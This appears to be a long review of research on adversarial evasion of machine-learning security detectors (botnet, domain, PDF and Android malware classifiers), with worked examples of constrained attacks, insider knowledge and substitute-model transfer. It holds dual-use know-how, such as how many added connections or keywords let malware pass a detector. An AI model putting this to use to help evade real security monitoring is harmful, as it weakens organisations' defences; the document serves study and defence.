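Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, write that many published attacks on malware detectors stop at the feature vector and never produce a program. They compare bytes with pixels. Both take values from 0 to 255, so the same algorithm can alter either one. A slightly altered pixel still gives a valid image, but altering a byte among a program's instructions may stop the program from working. Park and Yener therefore see no immediate threat in an evasive feature vector without a matching program.

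### Four constraints on a network connection

A feature vector has to meet four kinds of constraint before it can describe an input that is of any use to the attacker. Network connections provide examples of all four:

- *Immutable features* are those the attacker cannot change. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the example of round-trip time, which depends on the network.
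- *Allowed ranges* limit each feature separately. A connection cannot have a negative number of packets, for example.
- *Dependencies* are relationships between features. An average must equal the total divided by the count, and more packets usually mean more bytes.
- *Preserved function* means that the altered input still does what the attacker needs. An attack meant to shut down a server must still shut it down.

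Software can use the feature vector alone to check ranges and dependencies, but not to check what a connection does, because two connections with identical statistics may do different things.

Suppose a connection lasts 20 seconds and carries 10 packets with 5,000 bytes in total. An attack that ignores dependencies might change the features to the values in the third column below.

| Feature | Original | Unconstrained attack | Most that 40 packets allow |
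|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Bytes sent | 5,000 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Duration in seconds | 20 | 1,500 | about 1,170 |

*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) explains where such limits come from. A packet holds at most 1,500 bytes, so 40 packets hold at most 60,000. Zeek, a tool that logs network connections, treats a connection as closed after a period of silence, for example 30 seconds. Forty packets have 39 gaps, so the logged duration can't exceed about 39 × 30 = 1,170 seconds. Each of the three values in the third column is ordinary on its own, but no connection could have all three.

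Chernikova and Oprea encountered this problem when they used the Carlini–Wagner attack on a classifier that detects malicious internet domains. The attack succeeded 98% of the time at an L2 distance of 20, but it produced impossible vectors. In one, only one computer had contacted the domain, so the average number of connections per computer should have equalled the total, but the attack set the total to 233.56 and the average to 59.94.

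### How FENCE keeps the features consistent

FENCE is an algorithm for attacking neural networks while respecting constraints of this kind. Before running it, the attacker lists the features that can change and groups those that depend on one another into families. Each family has one representative feature. In the network example, the number of packets represents a family that also includes bytes and duration. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

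1. Compute the gradient of the objective, such as the score for "malicious", for every feature that can change. Select the feature with the largest gradient.
2. If that feature has no dependents, take a gradient step on it alone. Then project the vector back to within the permitted L2 distance of the original.
3. If the feature belongs to a family, take a gradient step on the family's representative. Then update the dependent features, cutting off any value outside its limits and recalculating averages, minimums and maximums.
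4. If the family update has moved the vector too far from the original, halve the step and repeat the update.
5. Remove the selected feature from the list and check the label. If the label is still "malicious", return to step 1, up to a fixed number of rounds.
6. Once the label has changed, convert the vector into raw data, such as new entries in a connection log.

In the example above, step 3 would set the packets to 40 and then cut the bytes from 90,000 to 60,000.

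Chernikova and Oprea tried the seemingly simpler approach of running an ordinary attack on the domain classifier and repairing its output afterwards. They kept the representative features from the Carlini–Wagner attack and recalculated the features that depend on them. Only 2 of 412 attempts (about 0.5%) succeeded, compared with 98.3% for FENCE at the same distance. Presumably the ordinary attack had relied on the inconsistent values that the repair removed.

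### Botnet traffic and malicious domains

The first test of FENCE used recorded traffic from a Czech university, where some computers belonged to a botnet, a group of infected machines under one attacker's control. The classifier had to identify the infected machines from 756 statistics about each computer's traffic in one-minute windows. The attacker could change the 432 statistics that described outgoing traffic, but only by adding connections, so the botnet's existing activity continued. Chernikova and Oprea also assumed that the attacker could not edit the logs.

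FENCE succeeded 99% of the time at an L2 distance of 16. In one case, the attacker changed the label to "benign" by adding 12 connections, each of which lasted about seven minutes and had 87 packets of 1,292 bytes. Attacks at distances above 10 needed at most 12 new connections.

Chernikova and Oprea consider these changes stealthy, partly because each added connection sends about 112,000 bytes, less than the training data's average of about 151,000. But a few enormous connections inflate that average. The median connection sends only 415 bytes, and 95% send less than about 51,000. The added connections would therefore be among the largest 5%, and a simple rule for unusually large transfers might catch them.

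The other application was the domain classifier, which Chernikova and Oprea trained on data from a company network with more than 100,000 computers. It used 89 features, of which the attacker could change 31. Successful attacks changed about four features on average. An attack that chose features at random but still used the gradient to decide how to change them succeeded 91.7% of the time, so picking the most influential feature at each step helped only a little.

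The domain result is further from a real attack than the botnet result. Chernikova and Oprea had the company's features but not the web traffic they were computed from, so "feasible" here means only that the feature values are consistent. One successful example increased the time since a domain's registration from 349 days to 3,616, which would require waiting almost nine years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge this difficulty and note that an attacker could mark the feature as immutable.

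They also examined class imbalance by training versions of the domain classifier with 1, 5, 15, 25 and 50 benign domains for every malicious one. They then attacked 62 examples that every version had classified correctly. Greater imbalance made attacks easier at a given distance. At a distance of 20, some attacks on the balanced version failed, while all attacks on the other versions succeeded.

Chernikova and Oprea suggest two reasons. Less accurate models are easier to attack, and a model trained mostly on benign examples tends to predict "benign", the label the attacker wants. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the version with a ratio of 25 separated the classes better than the balanced one. Imbalance matters in practice because malicious activity is usually rare. The company's full dataset had about 130 benign domains for every malicious one, a greater imbalance than any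 they tested.

In another test, the attacker knew the features but not the network's architecture or training data. Attacks prepared on one network succeeded against two others 42% to 58% of the time with balanced classes, and at least 96% of the time with a ratio of 50.

### Searching among real objects

FENCE searches the feature space and converts the answer into raw data at the end. Pierazzi and colleagues instead define the attack as a search over changes to the object. The attacker applies a sequence of changes T to an object z, such as adding code to an app, and looks for the sequence that minimises

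f(φ(T(z))), where T(z) satisfies every problem-space constraint

The function f is negative when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label. Pierazzi and colleagues divide the constraints into four types:

- *Available transformations* are the changes that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it.
- *Preserved semantics* is their term for preserved function, which the attacker checks by running tests on the altered object.
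- *Plausibility* means that the object looks normal to a person who inspects it.
- *Robustness to preprocessing* means that routine cleaning, such as deleting unused code, does not undo the change.

Ranges and dependencies in the feature space follow from these problem-space constraints, but some of the constraints have no equivalent there. Pierazzi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack that added entries to the file listing an Android app's permissions. The app still worked and the feature vector was valid, but a defender could find the unused permissions and delete them before classification.

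Changing a real object can also alter features that the attacker didn't intend to touch. A new function call needs valid parameters and may need an extra software library, and both can affect the feature vector. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes *side-effect features* and write them as η (eta), so the model receives x + δ + η instead of x + δ. Side effects may help or hurt the attacker, who usually can't calculate them in advance.

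Side effects make it risky to stop just past the decision boundary. Suppose an attacker lowers a malware score from 2.0 to −0.2, where scores below zero mean "legitimate". If the side effects add 0.3, the final score is 0.1 and the attack fails. If the attacker had aimed for −1.0, the same side effects would leave a score of −0.7. Finding the smallest perturbation is therefore a less useful goal here than it is for images.

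Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about when a real attack exists. The first is that a real attack requires a successful perturbation within the feature-space constraints, so if a defender could prove that there is none, no permitted change to the object would work. The second is that such a perturbation doesn't guarantee a real attack by itself, but it does if the attacker can also produce every permitted perturbation exactly, with no side effects. Images nearly meet this condition because the attacker can set each pixel independently, but programs generally don't.

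To test their approach, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a linear classifier that detects Android malware from the presence or absence of components such as permissions and web addresses. They assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. They only added code to the malicious apps, copying working pieces from benign ones, so that the malicious functions would survive. Using a dataset of about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly, which forces an attacker to change more features. They generated thousands of evasive apps, each in a few minutes on average. The inverse feature-mapping problem therefore makes attacks on software more laborious but doesn't prevent them.

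### How much protection constraints provide

Sheatsley and colleagues expected network constraints to make classifiers more robust, since the attacker has fewer vectors to choose from. They tested this on two standard collections of network records, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. Their algorithm learned the constraints from the training data, starting from the protocol (the basic set of rules a connection follows). It allowed a feature to appear with a protocol if at least one training record contained both.

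They then adapted JSMA, a greedy attack that changes only a few features, to obey these constraints. If the attack selected a service that only runs over the TCP protocol, the algorithm switched the whole record to TCP and set any incompatible features to zero. More than 95% of attacks succeeded, about the same as on image classifiers. In one NSL-KDD run, they needed to change about four features on average.

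That success rate partly reflects weak classifiers. The NSL-KDD models had an average accuracy of 77%, and in the same run the model labelled 2,532 of 6,416 malicious records "benign" before anyone altered them. The researchers attacked only the other 3,884. The success rate was at least 99% for three of the four attack types, but only 4% for "user to root" attacks, in which someone with an ordinary account gains administrator rights. That type is probably the closest to an insider's position.

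A more serious problem is that a record can follow the protocol without describing a working attack. The algorithm often changed the service to IRC, a chat system, because most training records with that value were benign. An IRC connection is valid, but an attack on a web server can't reach that server over IRC.

Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify that an altered attack still works. Instead, they made random sets of features immutable, reasoning that some features must stay fixed to preserve the attack. They generated more than 17 million adversarial examples from 317 records that the model had classified with high confidence. The success rate began to fall when the number of features the attacker controlled dropped to about 12 of 41, and was slightly under 50% with five. These rates are averages over random sets, but the features a real attacker controls are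 not random, and one feature that carries a lot of information about the attack may be more useful to the attacker than five that carry little.

In *Constraining Adversarial Attacks On Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, which also used two intrusion-detection datasets, Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024) found that constraints make a greater difference. They restricted which features could change and what values those features could take, enforced dependencies, and required the altered traffic to preserve the statistical distribution of the data. They reported that these constraints had a "significant impact" on the success of white-box attacks.

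Different constraints probably explain much of this disagreement. Sheatsley and colleagues let the attacker use any feature that had appeared with the chosen protocol, even if the resulting combination was very unusual. Requiring the attacker to preserve the distribution could rule out many of those combinations. The data also matter. In NSL-KDD, 112 features were compatible with the TCP protocol but only 27 with UDP, so the same rules left the attacker much more freedom in TCP records. Sheatsley and colleagues also attribute part of the models' fragility to individual feature values that occurred mostly in benign traffic.

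An attack's success can depend as much on its method as on the constraints. Against the domain classifier, FENCE nearly always succeeded, while running an ordinary attack and then repairing its output to meet the same constraints almost never did. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that constraints protect a classifier, unless the researchers designed the attack for those constraints.

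### Acting in the world and writing to the pipeline

Some insiders can avoid these constraints because they don't need to create a real input. Monitoring software records an action in a log, another program calculates features from the log, and then the model reads the features. These steps form the *feature pipeline*, and an insider's task depends on which part they can alter.

An employee who can change the features only through real activity faces all the constraints. To change the total number of bytes, the employee must make some computer send more or fewer bytes, which also changes related features. The original activity must still achieve its purpose. The attacker in the botnet experiment was in a similar position, able to add connections but not edit the log.

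A data engineer with write access to the calculated features could enter the vector x + δ directly. The engineer would not have to solve the inverse feature-mapping problem, and the original activity keeps its function because it has already happened, so the only remaining constraints are the pipeline's own checks. The impossible vector with 233.56 connections would be useless to the employee, but the engineer could submit it if no software compared the average with the total. Results from unconstrained attacks are therefore more relevant to the engineer than results from FENCE.

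An administrator who can edit the log but not the features falls between an attacker who can change the features directly and one who has to produce real activity. The altered entries must have a valid format, but they don't have to describe anything that really happened. The pipeline calculates the features from these entries, so averages and totals agree automatically.

Sheatsley and colleagues say it may be unreasonable to assume that an attacker has direct access to a detector's input. That is fair for most outsiders, but some employees need this access to do their jobs. They also compare white-box access to an insider threat. However, an engineer who can read every weight but cannot change the log or the features still has to produce a real input.

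Someone who changes only the features in the pipeline can leave evidence, because a defender can recalculate the features from an intact copy of the log and find the discrepancy. Recalculation reveals nothing when an employee changes their actual behaviour, because the features still match the log.

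## What the attacker gains from knowing the features, the architecture and the weights

Most of the worked examples so far assume that the attacker knows the whole detector, but few insiders do. What an attacker can calculate depends on which parts they know.

### What an attacker can do with each part

An attacker who knows the *feature set* knows which changes can affect the classifier's score. An employee who doesn't know that a monitoring system counts night-time logins has no reason to change when they log in. Even a full list of weights is useless without the features, because a weight of −0.1 on input 37 is no help to an attacker who doesn't know what input 37 measures. With the features alone, the attacker can't calculate how far a change would move the score. But if they have an input that the classifier labels "legitimate", they can alter their own input to match its features, which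 is called a *mimicry attack*.

*Preprocessing* is whatever the software does to a measurement before the model receives it. Developers often standardise features by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If the number of bytes sent has a standard deviation of 50,000, a change of 0.3 in the standardised feature corresponds to 15,000 bytes. An attacker who knows the weights but not the standard deviation can tell whether to send more or fewer bytes, but can't calculate how many. It also helps the attacker to know whether a feature is capped. The PDF detector described earlier capped each keyword count at 100, so the 101st occurrence of a keyword had no effect.

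The *model type and architecture* determine which attack methods will work. An attacker can follow the gradient of a neural network but has to search for adversarial inputs to a tree ensemble. If the model is linear, a single calculation gives the best direction for every input. However, the attacker can't compute a gradient from the architecture without the weights. A linear model with 100 features could have any of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of weight signs, and an attacker who picks one at random is making a random perturbation, which almost never reaches the boundary.

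An attacker who has the *weights*, and also knows the features and the architecture, can calculate how any perturbation would change the score, choose the direction in which to perturb the input, and run the attacks described earlier.

An attacker who knows the *threshold* knows how large the perturbation must be. In the 100-feature example the threshold is zero, and ε = 0.2 is enough to reach it. If the security team lowers the threshold to −0.5 to catch more files, the attacker needs ε = 0.25. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can choose ε = 0.3, which lowers the score to −1.0 and works for any threshold above that. The perturbation may then be larger than necessary, but its direction is the same.

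*Training data* can partly make up for missing weights, because the attacker can train a similar model on them, as the next section explains. They also contain the legitimate examples that a mimicry attack needs. But they don't always reveal the features. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an organisation that stores raw network packets and calculates the features just before training. An attacker who copied the packets would still have to guess which features the model uses.

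Finally, an attacker who knows about a defence can account for it when computing the perturbation. For instance, if a second model also checks each file, the attacker needs a perturbation that lowers both models' scores. An attacker who doesn't know about the second model may find the best perturbation for the first and still be caught.

### Knowing 50 of the 100 features

Each weight in the 100-feature example is +0.1 or −0.1, and the malicious file has a score of 2.0. Suppose the attacker knows 50 of the features and the signs of their weights, and leaves the other 50 alone. Changing each known feature by ε lowers the score by 50 × 0.1ε = 5ε. With ε = 0.3 the shift is 1.5, half of what an attacker with full knowledge achieves. The score falls to 0.5 and the label is still "malicious". The attacker needs ε = 0.4 to reach the boundary.

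More generally, an attacker who knows k features needs ε = 20/k:

| Features known | Score after ε = 0.3 | ε needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.0 | 0.20 |
| 75 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.00 |

Halving the number of known features doubles the change needed in each one. If an attack requires changing 100 features by 0.2 each, an attacker who knows only 50 of them must change each by 0.4. If no feature can change by more than 0.3, the attacker needs to know at least 67. The L2 length of the perturbation grows more slowly than the change per feature, from 2.0 to 2.8, because the attacker is changing fewer features.

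An attacker might also know what all 100 features measure but be sure of the signs of only 50 weights. Guessing the other 50 signs doesn't help much. With ε = 0.3, the guessed half typically shifts the score by about 0.2 in either direction, and the chance that it provides the 0.5 shift still needed is less than 1%.

Real weights are rarely equal, so it also matters which features the attacker knows. Suppose that 20 of the features have weights of size 0.4 and the other 80 have weights of size 0.025, so that the L1 norm is still 10. An attacker who knows only the 20 heavy features needs ε = 0.25, compared with 0.2 under full knowledge, while one who knows only the 80 light features needs ε = 1.0. The number of leaked features is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

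### An attacker without the weights

Biggio and colleagues measured what an attacker loses by not having the weights. They compared a perfect-knowledge attack on the PDF detector, in which the attacker had the trained model, with a limited-knowledge attack, in which the attacker had neither the model nor its training data and had to train a copy on 100 files.

The experiment used 500 malicious and 500 benign files. The researchers trained each detector on half the files, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over five random splits. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files. They then counted how many malicious files it missed as the attacker added up to 50 keywords.

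An attacker with perfect knowledge could almost always evade a linear detector by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The attacker added the most useful keyword until its count reached the cap, then moved on to the next. With limited knowledge, the success rate was only slightly lower.

This attacker with "limited" knowledge still knew every feature and the correct type of model, and had 100 files from the same collection as the detector's training files. They also used the detector's labels for those files, but this made little difference because the detector labelled nearly all of them correctly. The experiment shows that an attacker with the features and similar data can do without the weights, but it doesn't test an attacker who lacks the features.

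Having the weights was also less of an advantage against neural networks than one might expect. The score was almost flat around many malicious files, so the gradient gave the attacker nothing to follow. Biggio and colleagues got around this by changing what the attacker minimises to

g(x) − λ · (estimated density of benign files near x)

The second term pulls the file towards areas of the feature space where benign files are common, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the pull. To calculate this term, the attacker needs examples of benign files but not the model's weights. The term made attacks on neural networks considerably more successful, but it hindered attacks on linear detectors by drawing the attacker away from the most direct path. According to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), these experiments were the first to show that non-linear malware detectors are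 vulnerable to evasion.

### PDFrate: adding knowledge one part at a time

*Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) tested how much an attacker's knowledge helped against PDFrate, a working online service that scored uploaded PDF files. PDFrate's model was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and the score was the percentage of trees that voted "malicious". The model used 202 features, 135 of which its developers had described publicly.

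Šrndić and Laskov wrote software that could alter 68 of PDFrate's features, 35 of them freely and 33 only by increasing them. The software worked because PDFrate searched a file's raw bytes for patterns without interpreting the file's structure, so content that a PDF reader ignores could still change the features. It left the malicious part of the file unchanged.

The researchers started with 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training data. PDFrate gave all but three of them a score of 100%. In every scenario, the attacker knew the 135 published features. In some, the attacker also knew the training data, the type of classifier, or both. An attacker without the training data used another collection of about 10,000 files, and one who didn't know the type of classifier trained a support vector machine (SVM) instead of a random forest. The attacker prepared everything offline and submitted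 only the final files. A separate analysis service confirmed that those files were still malicious.

The researchers tried two attacks. In the mimicry attack, the attacker copied the features of 30 different benign files in turn and kept the version that scored lowest on the attacker's own model. The gradient attack came from Biggio and colleagues, and included their method of making the modified file more like benign ones. It worked only in the scenarios with an SVM, since a random forest has no useful gradient.

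| What the attacker knew | Best attack available | Median PDFrate score |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Gradient | about 34% |
| Features and classifier type | Mimicry | 37% |
| Features and training data | Gradient | 29% |
| Features, training data and classifier type | Mimicry | 28% |

Knowing the features alone accounted for most of the fall from 100%. Also knowing the training data lowered the median by about 5 more points, and adding the classifier type lowered it by 1 more. An attacker who knew the type but not the data did slightly worse than one who knew neither, because using the correct model ruled out the gradient attack. Knowing the type did help the mimicry attack, whose median was 42% with the features alone.

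PDFrate had no official threshold, so these scores don't translate directly into labels. With a threshold of 50%, at least three-quarters of the files in each row would have passed as benign. A threshold of 25% would have caught more than half of them, although it would presumably also have flagged more benign files.

Having the training data also let the attacker predict PDFrate's scores. An attacker with the right type of classifier but different training data got a median score of 18% on their own copy, whereas PDFrate gave the same files a median of 37%. With the original training data, the two medians were 29% and 28%. The different data was evidently a poor match, since an SVM trained on it was only 61% accurate on PDFrate's training files.

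Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowledge of the features contributes most to an attack. But every attacker in the study had that knowledge, so the experiment can't show how an attacker would do without it. The researchers left out scenarios with little feature knowledge because they knew of no technique for them. The results do show that an incomplete list of features can be enough for an attack to work. The attacker didn't know a third of PDFrate's features, and knew another third that the attack software couldn't change.

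The attacks on PDFrate did not require an insider, because the features came from published documents and the training data were available to researchers. A developer of PDFrate would also have known the other 67 features, but the study does not estimate how much knowing them would have helped.

A developer would also have known about the defence. PDFrate's designers had proposed training the model on malicious files altered the way they expected attackers to alter them. Šrndić and Laskov tested this on their own copy of the model. It worked well when the training files matched the attack, but accuracy fell below 10% against a different attack. An insider who knew which attack the designers had prepared for could choose another.

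### What happens when the features are hidden

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, tested attackers who didn't know all the features. They describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

- *Features*: which features the attacker knows.
- *Algorithm*: what the attacker knows about the learning algorithm, including the architecture and its settings.
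- *Instances*: which labelled examples the attacker has.
- *Leverage*: which features the attacker can change.

Analyses of insider attacks benefit from separating knowledge of the features from leverage, which is the ability to change them. An employee may know that a monitoring system uses their job title but be unable to change it. Conversely, someone who adds pages to a document changes its size whether or not they know that size is a feature. Researchers often leave out their assumptions about knowledge and leverage. Of the five evasion attacks that Suciu and colleagues reviewed, three didn't specify what the attacker knew about the features, and four didn't specify which features the attacker could change.

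Their own evasion experiment used JSMA, an attack that alters a few pixels at a time, against a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. They made 100 attempts in each condition, preparing each image on the attacker's own model and then testing it on the target.

| What the attacker lacked | Success against the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | 80% |
| The outer 3 pixels on each side | 7% |
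| The outer 6 pixels on each side | 3% |
| One of the network's hidden layers | 10% |
| Half the neurons in the fully connected layers | 20% |
| 30% of the training images | 18% |
| The exact training images (partly replaced by similar ones) | 18–19% |

Removing a border of 3 pixels from an image of 28 by 28 leaves 62% of the pixels, and removing 6 leaves about 33%. (The paper's text gives nearly the same percentages as the share removed, which appears to be a slip.)

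The low success rates don't come from having fewer pixels to change. In another condition, an attacker who knew the whole model but could alter only the central 62% of the image still succeeded 80% of the time. An attacker whose changes fell in the same central area, but who didn't know about the border, succeeded 7% of the time.

The hidden features don't explain that entire gap, though. Training on cropped images produces a different model, so the attacker also lacked the exact weights. Attackers who saw every pixel but had somewhat different training images reached only 18–19%. Most of the drop from 80% therefore seems to come from not having the target's weights, and a smaller part from the missing pixels. The outermost pixels of these images are also nearly always blank, so hiding them conceals very little about the digit.

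By contrast, losing the weights made hardly any difference to Biggio's attacker. The most likely explanation is that the two attacks stop at different points. JSMA stops as soon as the label changes on the attacker's own model, so even a small difference between that model and the target can undo it. Biggio's attacker kept lowering the score for as long as the limit on added keywords allowed, so the attack could still succeed when the models differed slightly. The tasks also differ, since a PDF detector has two labels, whereas the digit attack had to produce one particular wrong digit out of nine. If the stopping point does explain the results, an attacker without the weights can compensate to some extent by making a larger change.

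A poisoning attack that Suciu and colleagues tested on Drebin, the Android malware detector, gives clearer evidence about hidden features. The attack succeeded 50% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge, and 33–35% of the time when the attacker used a different training algorithm or the wrong settings. It succeeded 12% of the time when the attacker knew 60% of the features, and 3% when the attacker knew 20%. On this detector, hiding features reduced the attack's success far more than hiding the details of the algorithm. These figures don't carry over directly to evasion, which works differently from poisoning.

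### Which knowledge an attacker can realistically get

These experiments give the attacker certain knowledge and measure the result. Apruzzese and colleagues ask how likely an attacker is to have the knowledge in the first place. They consider network intrusion detection systems, which look for signs of an attack in an organisation's traffic, and list five "powers" that an attacker may hold over one:

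- *Training data*: reading the data, writing to them, or neither.
- *Feature set*: full, partial or no knowledge.
- *Detection model*: full, partial or no knowledge of the trained model.
- *Oracle*: unlimited, limited or no feedback from the detector on the attacker's inputs.
- *Manipulation depth*: changing real traffic (problem space) or the calculated features (feature space).

Their attacker is an outsider who has already infected at least one computer on the network and wants to stay hidden. They judge that this attacker will realistically know some of the features. Detectors of this kind all analyse network traffic, and many use similar statistics, so an expert can guess that connection duration is probably one of the features. The full list is much harder to get, because it is as well protected as the model.

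Apruzzese and colleagues consider access to the model unrealistic because a detector runs on a machine that only a few devices can contact and that requires high administrative privileges. Even an attacker who reached it might not find readable code, which developers may keep elsewhere. If a vendor supplies the detector, the attacker would probably have to break into the vendor's network as well. Apruzzese and colleagues also regard feedback on whether a perturbation worked as hard to obtain.

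Apruzzese and colleagues consider the most realistic attacker to be one who changes real traffic, knows some of the features, and has no access to the data, the model or its output. Such an attacker can still do damage. They describe an experiment by Aiken and Scott-Hayward in which the attacker knew only some of the features, and the detection rate fell from 99.9% to 70%. The detector still caught most of the malicious traffic, but an intruder may need only one connection to get through.

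These judgements are based on how organisations usually deploy detectors, not on a count of real attacks. They are plausible for an outsider, but certain employees already have permissions that remove some of the obstacles.

### Data scientists, analysts and ordinary employees

Apruzzese and colleagues don't rank employees, but they do describe who can reach each part of a detector. An organisation that runs its own detector has access to the model's parameters, the feature set and the training data. One that buys a detector usually sees only the alerts, and may be able to add a few rules of its own. From this we can infer roughly what different employees would know:

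| Role | Detector built in-house | Detector bought from a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist on the project | Features, preprocessing, architecture, weights and training data | Little more than the alerts, if that |
| Security analyst | Alerts, probably the threshold, and some of the features | Alerts and the organisation's own rules |
| Ordinary employee | Guesses about the features | Guesses about the features |

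The data scientist opens the in-house model as part of their job, and so has access to its weights. Apruzzese and colleagues call knowledge of the weights unrealistic because an outsider would have to break into a protected system, but that reason does not apply to the data scientist. Aloraini and colleagues in effect described this role when they treated white-box attacks as insider attacks. If the organisation buys its detector, the equivalent person works for the vendor, and may be able to study a model that hundreds of customers use.

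An analyst who investigates alerts every day learns which kinds of activity trigger them, and so learns many of the features and the signs of their weights without seeing the weights' values. In the 100-feature example, that could be enough for the 50-feature attack. The analyst can also see which activity raises an alert, feedback that outsiders struggle to get.

An ordinary employee knows little more about the model than an outsider does, and may know less than an expert outsider about how detectors work. But the employee knows what normal work looks like in the organisation, which helps with mimicry, and may have heard about particular features from a company policy or a colleague's warning. Partial knowledge of the features therefore still seems to be the realistic case for this role.

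### Why someone who controls the detector might still need a perturbation

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a rational attacker who has taken over the detection system can achieve their goals more directly and reliably than with subtle adversarial attacks. Such an attacker could, for instance, turn the detector off or add an exception for their own computer. If they are right, the data scientist's knowledge is much less important.

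An insider who can change the running detector without anyone noticing probably has little need for adversarial examples. Many organisations make such changes difficult to hide, for example by requiring a colleague to approve each one and keeping a record of it. People may also notice if the detector suddenly stops raising alerts. An adversarial example leaves the detector unchanged, so even an administrator might prefer one if the organisation monitors the detector's configuration more closely than the traffic.

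The objection also applies to fewer people than it first appears to, because it concerns control of the detector, and calculating a perturbation takes only knowledge of it. Apruzzese and colleagues distinguish between read and write access to training data, but they are less careful about the detector itself, treating any direct access to it as a compromise of the whole defence. In practice, a data scientist may be able to open a saved copy of the model to study its mistakes, while a separate team decides which version goes into use. That data scientist can calculate a perturbation from the weights but can't change them in the running system. Šrndić and Laskov had even less access, as they worked from published descriptions and could not alter PDFrate.

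A data scientist who moves to another team or leaves the company can lose their permissions but still keeps their knowledge of the model. They may go from full control of the model to none, and perturbing its inputs might then be their only way to attack it.

Old knowledge becomes less accurate when the organisation retrains the model or replaces some of its features. If retraining reverses the signs of 10 of the 100 weights in the worked example, a former data scientist who relies on the old signs needs ε = 0.25 instead of 0.2. As in the earlier calculation, 25 wrong signs raise this to 0.4, and 50 make the old weights useless. How quickly a real detector changes this much depends on how often its owners retrain it and how different the new data are. PDFrate's owners did not retrain it periodically, so for an attack on that system, year-old knowledge might have been as accurate as current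 knowledge.

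## Attacks built on a substitute model

An attacker who lacks the target's weights can train their own model, find adversarial examples for it, and hope the examples also fool the target. Researchers call the attacker's model a *substitute* or *surrogate*. Biggio and colleagues used one in their limited-knowledge attack on the PDF detector, and Šrndić and Laskov used one against PDFrate. The procedure has four steps, and inside knowledge can help with each.

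1. *Gather data.* The attacker needs labelled examples similar to the target's training data. An outsider has to find a public collection or build one, whereas a security analyst may have years of alerts that colleagues have already marked as real or false.
2. *Train the substitute.* The attacker computes features from the data and fits a model to them. Knowing the feature set and the preprocessing helps most here. Knowing the type of model is useful but less important.
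3. *Attack the substitute.* The attacker has all of the substitute's weights, so every white-box method is available. Someone who knows the target's threshold can judge how far past the boundary to go.
4. *Apply the result to the target.* The attacker produces a real input with the altered features, subject to all the constraints on real inputs. It helps to know whether the organisation has retrained the model recently.

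If the attacker already has labelled data, the target plays no part until step 4.

### How much of the attack carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much a substitute-based attack affects the target. Let ∇L be the gradient of the target's loss at the original input, and ∇L̂ the gradient of the substitute's loss. A small perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about δ·∇L. The attacker doesn't know ∇L, so they take a step of L2 length ε along their own gradient, which makes δ = ε∇L̂/‖∇L̂‖₂. The target's loss then rises by approximately

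ε(∇L̂ · ∇L) / ‖∇L̂‖₂

This increase is at most ε‖∇L‖₂, which is what a white-box attacker would get with the same ε. The attacker reaches that maximum when the two gradients point in the same direction, even if their lengths differ. The formula is a first-order approximation that treats the target's gradient as constant along the step, so it is reliable only for small perturbations or nearly linear models.

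Demontis and colleagues use three measures to explain why some attacks transfer better than others:

- *Size of input gradients* (S) is ‖∇L‖₂, the length of the target's gradient. It limits what any attacker can achieve with a given ε. Strong regularisation usually reduces it.
- *Gradient alignment* (R) is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The increase in loss is approximately ε × S × R, so R is the share of the white-box effect that carries over. An R of zero means that the attack has no effect, and a negative R means that it makes the correct label more secure.
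- *Variability of the loss* (V) is how much the substitute's loss at a given input varies when the attacker trains it on different samples from the same source. V isn't in the formula. If it is high, the attack may be exploiting an accident of one training sample that the target doesn't share.

An attacker with no access to the target can't measure S or R, but can estimate V by training the substitute several times.

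### How many wrong signs an attack can tolerate

In the 100-feature example, each weight is +0.1 or −0.1 and the malicious file has a score of 2.0. Suppose that the substitute has the wrong sign for a share q of the weights. Moving a feature by ε lowers the target's score by 0.1ε if the sign is right and raises it by 0.1ε if the sign is wrong. The total fall is therefore

10ε(1 − q) − 10εq = 10ε(1 − 2q)

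With ε = 0.3, the score falls by 3(1 − 2q). The label changes only if this drop is more than 2, which requires q to be below 1/6. The attack can therefore succeed with 16 wrong signs but not with 17.

| Wrong signs | Fall in score | Final score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | −1.00 | legitimate |
| 10 | 2.40 | −0.40 | legitimate |
| 16 | 2.04 | −0.04 | legitimate |
| 17 | 1.98 | 0.02 | malicious |
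| 25 | 1.50 | 0.50 | malicious |
| 50 | 0 | 2.00 | malicious |

If the substitute's weights also all have the same magnitude, 1 − 2q is exactly the gradient alignment R.

An attacker can make more errors with a larger perturbation. The limit on q is 0.5 − 0.1/ε, which is 30% for ε = 0.5 and 40% for ε = 1. With ε = 0.2, which is just enough to reach the boundary with perfect knowledge, a single mistake makes the attack fail. Demontis and colleagues therefore push each input as far past the substitute's boundary as the perturbation limit allows, instead of looking for the smallest change that works.

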